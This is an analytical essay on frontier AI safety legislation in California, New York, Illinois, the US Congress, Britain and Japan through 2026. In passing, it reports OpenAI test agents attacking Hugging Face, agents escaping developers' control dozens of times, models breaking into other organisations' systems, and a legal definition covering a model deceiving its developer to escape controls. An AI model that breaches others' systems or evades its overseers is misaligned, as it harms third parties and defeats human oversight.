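The California Legislature defined two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb used for the EU's threshold, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

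SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then adds, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it responds to serious incidents. It must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the AI Act, whose exemption for research and testing is disputed.

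Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. A system card meets the requirement if it contains this information. A company could no longer justify a late report merely by calling the release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the law does not treat a model as deployed when outsiders are given access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

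Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow, covering the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

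It is doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face under this definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so a lawyer might argue that their conduct fell under the last category, but the state would still have to show that the conduct made a catastrophe materially more likely. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to fill part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

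SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who notices a danger outside their own job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

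### When a company breaks its own framework

The duty to "comply with" the framework makes a company's voluntary promise legally binding. The legislature wrote in the act that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore kept the frameworks and added a penalty for developers that don't follow them.

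Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new frontier model for help with biological weapons before release. A rival announces a similar model, and the developer releases its own before the experts have finished. Under the Seoul commitments, breaking this promise would have had no legal consequence. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. If the developer also claims in its transparency report that the experts finished their tests, it commits a second violation and the maximum penalty rises to $2 million.

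A penalty of $1 million is 0.005 per cent of this company's annual revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2 per cent. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. If waiting a month for the experts would cost the Californian developer $50 million in sales, it would save money by breaking its promise and paying the penalty. The law does not define how to count violations, so a court might find several in one episode, but it would have to find a great many for the penalties to exceed the lost sales. Bad publicity, or a court record that injured people could cite in their own lawsuits, would probably worry a large company more than the penalty.

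The law could also discourage companies from making specific promises, because a promise of outside tests is easier to break than a promise to "consider" them. Stelling and colleagues had already found much of the wording in companies' frameworks too vague to check. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety.

A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also keep its best-known safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, the company could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53, though a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

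### New York, Illinois and California's later laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Some of the industry had fought the bill hard. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress.

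Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date for audits as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The duty to publish a framework also begins in January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

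The audit fills a gap in SB 53, because the Attorney General can hardly punish a company for departing from its framework without knowing about the departure. But an auditor who checks compliance could also certify a company that followed a weak framework.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of competent assessors. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems for developers that volunteer. It puts no duty on developers, so it is not an AI safety law by the definition used here, although the office of its author, Senator McNerney, described it as the first AI safety law of its kind in the country. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding ones. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with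 standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. It does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
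| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
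| California SB 813 (from January 2027) | Developers that volunteer | None unless a developer takes part | Voluntary | None for staying out |
| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | AI auditors | Registration and standards of independence | Sets rules for auditors but does not require audits | None for developers that hire no auditor |

OpenAI's position changed a good deal over these two years. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but backed the Illinois bill, which trade groups opposed, according to da Costa in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. A month after that bill became law, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face gave the company an obvious reason to look responsible, but it had supported the Illinois bill before the attack. It also hoped that similar state laws would lead to a national standard, so that it wouldn't have to follow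 fifty different sets of rules. A large company that already publishes a framework and pays for outside tests can also meet these duties more cheaply than most of its competitors, much as DuPont could with the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons.

### Enforcement to December 2026

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, that it had not found this ability in testing, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.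 It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had written the framework itself, and it benefited from the ambiguity. The state is not known to have brought a case over the release.

After the attack on Hugging Face, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted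 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what had happened and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. But other companies' failures do not show whether OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were true.

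Bonta relied on two older laws rather than suing for penalties under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers conduct that endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Under these laws, a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from any misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a company violates its framework. The state also does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

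The civil penalties may be small. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled.

The case gives some support to people who said in 2016 that existing law could deal with AI. If Bonta wins, general laws on business conduct will have covered an incident that the state's new AI statute may not cover. But he could use those laws only after the attack, and part of his case relies on OpenAI's published promises about safety.

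Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so outside groups must use other laws. Unlike him, they must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult.

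By early December 2026, no court had ruled on either case, and no company was known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, which had been in effect for less than a year. Outsiders could not yet tell how often developers had reported incidents, because the Office of Emergency Services did not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

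## Where did the forecast hold? US federal law since 2016

Many of the companies that complained about differing state laws wanted Congress to replace them with one national standard. Congress did not write one, and it passed no AI safety law from 2016 through early December 2026. Anyone who expected the federal government to leave AI safety largely to the companies for a decade was therefore right about the outcome, though not necessarily about the reasons.

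### What Washington did instead

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. It told federal agencies to prioritize AI research, open more government data to researchers and train workers. It also told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to advise agencies on regulation. The order put no duties on developers, so it was not AI safety law.

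OMB followed with its memo in November 2020. It told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and not to hold AI to such a high standard that the public lost its benefits. It also told them to consider guidance, pilot programmes and voluntary standards as alternatives to new rules. This was close to what Thierer and colleagues had recommended in 2017. The memo does not count as AI safety law either, because it was advice to regulators about when to hold back.

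Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The act was mainly about research. It set up an office to coordinate research, supported research institutes, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks. The institute published the framework in January 2023, but companies could ignore it without penalty.

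Members of Congress proposed far more AI bills than they passed. The AI Index counted one federal bill mentioning AI in 2015, 130 in 2021, 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. About 2 per cent of the 2021 bills and about 10 per cent of the 2022 bills became law. Most of the laws were modest. One from 2022, for example, provided AI training for federal purchasing staff.

State legislatures enacted many more AI laws than Congress did. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few of the enacted bills were AI safety laws, but they show that the lack of federal legislation did not reflect a general American reluctance to legislate on AI.

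The Senate looked most likely to act in autumn 2023, when its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI. At the first, whose guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, he asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. That month Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing body for advanced models. But the forums produced no law, only a roadmap, published in May 2024, in which Schumer and three colleagues recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI and left safety rules to the committees.

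President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the hardest measure to classify. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it was protecting the weights, and what its red-teaming had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry and punishes wilful refusal.

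The reporting duty was therefore compulsory, and its purpose was to prevent severe harm. But it came from an executive order, not a statute, so the next president could remove it without Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty is best treated as a borderline case of AI safety law that lasted less than fifteen months.

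The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, does not count, for the same reason as other laws against deepfakes. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. An article in the National Law Review (2026) cited the act's strong bipartisan support as evidence that Congress preferred narrow bills about particular harms.

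### The fight over state laws

In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI before there was a federal law to replace state rules. The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the administration's main tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had forced the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A second attempt that year, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

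Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Blackburn had briefly accepted a five-year version before changing her mind, and once that compromise collapsed, senators had little to gain by defending the moratorium. But the result does show that hardly any senator would vote to preempt state laws without replacing them. Congress could have done that if it had trusted companies to govern themselves.

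Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it.

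None of these measures could preempt state law as a statute can. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the FTC had that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had to decide the Colorado question, because the state replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026 while lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI were pending. That law mainly concerned unfair decisions about people, so it was not AI safety law.

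The administration did oppose an AI safety bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill, much like California's SB 53, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. So besides declining to legislate itself, the federal government helped stop a state from doing so.

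### The bills of 2026

The most serious federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It defined catastrophic risk much as California law does, and would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework. Licensed auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems would check its compliance every six months.

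The draft also allowed larger penalties than California's law, SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation, however long it lasts. The draft would also have established in statute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and given it $300 million over three years.

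In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while still letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Both the preemption and the transparency and auditing duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

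Critics objected more to this exchange than to the safety rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. Fiefia objected to the timing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

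On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its ban on state rules was narrower, covering new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois did not give state officials this power.

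Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

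| Proposal | Main federal rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Safety frameworks, audits every six months, risk disclosures before release | Blocks state rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Blocks new state duties on developers in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline of November 2026 | Adds wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models | Keeps stricter state laws and overrides weaker ones |
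| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Shutdown capability, incident reports within 15 days, shutdown orders | Lieu says federal rules should be a minimum |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Bars release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Not its main subject |

Any of these would be AI safety law if passed, but as far as is publicly known, neither chamber had voted on any of them by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action up to September. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

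Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the elections of 3 November. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Trahan published her outline on 19 November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

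The new majorities take their seats in January 2027 but will not be able to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a safety law, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### Why was there no law?

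Congress's inaction in the first few years is easy to explain. Frontier models as later laws define them did not exist in 2017, and few members were asking for rules on catastrophic risk. Doing nothing was also consistent with the "not yet" position of the 2016 White House report. It is harder to explain why Congress passed nothing after 2023, when company leaders had told senators in person that the government should have a role.

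Deadlock in Congress is part of the reason the forecast held. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take over some of their work.

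AI100 and Marchant had both predicted this kind of obstacle, though they were thinking mainly of agencies rather than congressional committees. Disagreement over preemption made it worse, because industry wanted any federal law to replace differing state rules, while safety groups and many state legislators would not accept one that weakened state laws. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones.

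But priorities mattered as well as procedure, because Congress could act quickly when its leaders wanted to. In September 2026 senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which opponents said would help to build AI data centres. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), a critical account, reports that the Senate skipped the usual committee hearings and that the bill reached the president's desk after a House vote on 1 December. In September, 107 House Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but no vote on the main safety bills is known to have followed. The Associated Press describes the Republicans who led both chambers as having focused mostly on supporting innovation.

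The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) said major technology firms were increasingly pressing Congress for a federal standard that would displace state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claimed that this preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue it expected from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions about adoption and productivity.

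The industry still lost the Senate vote by 98 votes, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had requested a veto. Some developers also wanted federal safety rules. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity because they were also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Companies could have good reasons to want both, since an agreement to slow down might be illegal without an exemption. Lobbying probably did more to keep preemption in the negotiations than to stop safety rules directly, though this still made a law harder to pass.

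Competition with China is the reason opponents of safety rules give most openly. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said it was the argument he heard against them. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. He can veto bills, and members of his party controlled which ones came to the floor.

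Marchant had expected this reluctance in 2019. Still, competition with China doesn't justify opposing every safety requirement. Filing an incident report takes a large developer little time, and better protection of model weights would make it harder for China to steal them. Fear of China also led members of both parties to support tighter regulation of chip exports in late 2026. That fear can explain why Congress avoided rules that might slow American developers, but it doesn't explain why Congress passed no safety rules at all.

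Reliance on existing agencies has the longest history, running from the 2016 report through OMB's memo to the White House framework of March 2026. The framework preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's investigation of the AI industry shows what an existing agency can do. CBS News reported the investigation on 30 September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

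The FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, so it can punish a company that misled its customers about safety. It would find it much harder to act against a company that honestly described weak safeguards. The administration seems to have doubted for a while that existing powers were enough. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, officials considered requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. But the order that Trump signed in June made the reviews voluntary. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted the same week that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

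There is less evidence that trust in the industry held back legislation. The best evidence is that Trump encouraged "self-policing" when he signed the White House Accord in September 2026. But by then Congress had gone almost three years since Schumer's forums without passing a law, so the Accord cannot explain most of the delay. Trump's argument about competition also doesn't depend on trusting the companies to behave well.

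Most members of Congress who worked on AI safety did not argue that the companies' own rules were enough. Obernolte, a Republican who wanted to protect innovation, still proposed mandatory audits. The public did not seem ready to leave AI safety to companies either. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

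The voluntary commitments of July 2023 may still have had an indirect effect by making some senators feel less urgency. They came just before the Senate's forums, and Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes can weaken demand for stricter rules. But no prominent committee report or floor debate is known to show Congress examining the companies' arrangements and declining to legislate because it found them adequate. Trust in industry was therefore probably a minor cause. The lack of a federal law matched the forecast, but disagreement over preemption, Republican priorities and fear of losing to China explain it much better than self-regulation does.

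### Britain and Japan

Britain also went without a frontier AI law, although two successive governments expected to need one. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a plan for existing regulators to apply five principles, with no new statute. In February 2024 it wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate, once it understood the risks better. Before winning the election that July, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The new government then repeated the aim in softer terms in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation.

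By December 2026 the Labour government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay partly to a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration and to avoid driving AI companies away. Britain built one of the strongest public bodies for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. As in the United States, the absence of a law matches the forecast, but mostly for reasons other than the one predicted. The government has promised binding rules, so it has not concluded that voluntary ones are enough.

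Japan comes closest to choosing self-regulation for the reason the forecasters gave. In May 2025 its parliament passed an AI law, mainly to promote research and use. Under the law, companies should cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The law has no penalties for developers, so it is not AI safety law as defined here. A few months earlier, a government study group had recommended that Japan respect companies' initiative and limit new legal rules to problems that voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve.

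Japan's government did prefer voluntary action on principle, though its recommendation left room for law where voluntary action failed. But Japan had less at stake than the United States, because most leading frontier developers are American. Japan can benefit from the safety work that California or the European Union requires of them even if it passes no similar law itself.

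## Did the laws come because self-regulation failed?

Japan's government left AI developers to voluntary rules because it expected those rules to work, but this doesn't show that legislators in Brussels, California, New York and Illinois acted because such rules had failed. They might have acted because AI had become more capable than people expected in 2016, because some lawmakers had been planning to regulate it anyway, or because companies had come to want one set of rules. These explanations could all be partly true.

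### What lawmakers gave as their reasons

If failure means a serious accident, it came too late to explain most of the laws. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California and New York enacted their laws in 2025. The Illinois legislature had also passed its bill before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already listed the Illinois bill among those his company had helped to pass.

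If failure means that voluntary rules left gaps, the explanation fits California better, because its legislature cited uneven reporting as a reason for the law. But the legislature evidently thought well of the companies' safety frameworks, since it built the law around them.

The EU's legislators gave reasons other than the failure of self-regulation in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the AI Act. They warned that differing national rules would divide the single market, and that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. They also referred approvingly to the voluntary guidelines of 2019. But recitals are imperfect evidence of motive, because the EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market and had to give a market reason whatever its politicians thought of the companies.

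The governors mostly blamed federal inaction. Newsom presented Senate Bill 53 as a response to the lack of a federal framework, and Hochul complained when she signed New York's law that the federal government was lagging behind. Neither claimed that self-regulation had collapsed. But if they had thought the companies' promises were enough, the lack of federal rules would not have been a reason for a state law.

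### Faster progress than anyone planned for

The people who in 2016 advised waiting mostly had narrow programs in mind, and experts kept underestimating general-purpose models for years. In September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the second five-yearly report from Stanford's AI100 project, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, suggested that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end".

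AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The report's main conclusions, as listed in Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), were that more data and computing power had driven the chief advances in generative AI, that few people had predicted the result even five years earlier, and that risks that had once looked like science fiction were emerging. The 2016 panel had deliberately left out superintelligent machines.

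The timing and scope of the laws fit this explanation well. The European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models about six months after ChatGPT appeared, and the American frontier laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Companies also cite capabilities when explaining why they changed their minds. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company now supported some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

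Amodei gives a fuller account of why Anthropic did not ask for strict rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later.

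Anthropic's position is close to the "not yet" position of the 2016 White House report, but the White House relied on companies to volunteer information about their progress, while Anthropic came to support a legal duty to disclose it.

More capable models cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress and the British government saw the same models and passed no AI safety law. More dangerous models could also have led to stricter company rules instead of a statute. As models improved, a broken promise could do more harm, but this was a reason to legislate only for people who doubted that companies would keep their promises.

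### Brussels had started already

The European Parliament called for EU law on robotics when self-regulation of AI had hardly begun and could not yet have failed. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented a draft report calling for such law in May 2016, four months before the Partnership on AI began. The Parliament adopted a revised version in February 2017. It asked the Commission to propose rules on liability for damage caused by robots and to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI.

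The European Commission tried voluntary guidelines first, but Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation before organisations had finished testing them. In 2021 AI100 described the EU as "particularly active with concrete regulation", when few countries had moved decisively to regulate AI specifically.

This earlier work explains why European negotiators had a bill ready to amend when ChatGPT appeared. It does not explain the duties on the most powerful models, which were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and it explains little about California, where Scott Wiener introduced his first frontier bill in 2024.

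### Companies for and against regulation

In February 2025, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicted that mandatory rules would meet "stiff opposition" from companies and researchers, even if meant to prevent catastrophe, and that voluntary arrangements would be more likely to win support. Nineteen months later, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules, though it had taken several different positions by then.

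| Date | Position of OpenAI or its chief executive |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman proposes to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models |
| 24 May 2023 | Altman says OpenAI might leave the EU if it cannot comply with the AI Act, then withdraws the remark |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes California's Senate Bill 1047 and asks for federal rules instead |
| March 2025 | OpenAI proposes a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare developers from state laws |
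| May 2025 | Altman tells senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| August 2025 | OpenAI asks California to accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance with state rules |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI supports the Illinois bill, including annual audits |
| September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules |

The March 2025 proposal came closest to the full forecast, since it would have replaced binding state rules with voluntary cooperation. By August, OpenAI was objecting mainly to duplication. In a public post, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" and imagined state rules hampering California's aerospace companies during the Space Race. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

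Companies wanted a single set of rules partly because earlier laws had left them facing, or expecting to face, several. That wish cannot explain the AI Act's duties on model developers or the 2024 California bill, since much of the industry fought both, but it helps explain why SB 53 met less resistance and why later state laws resemble it.

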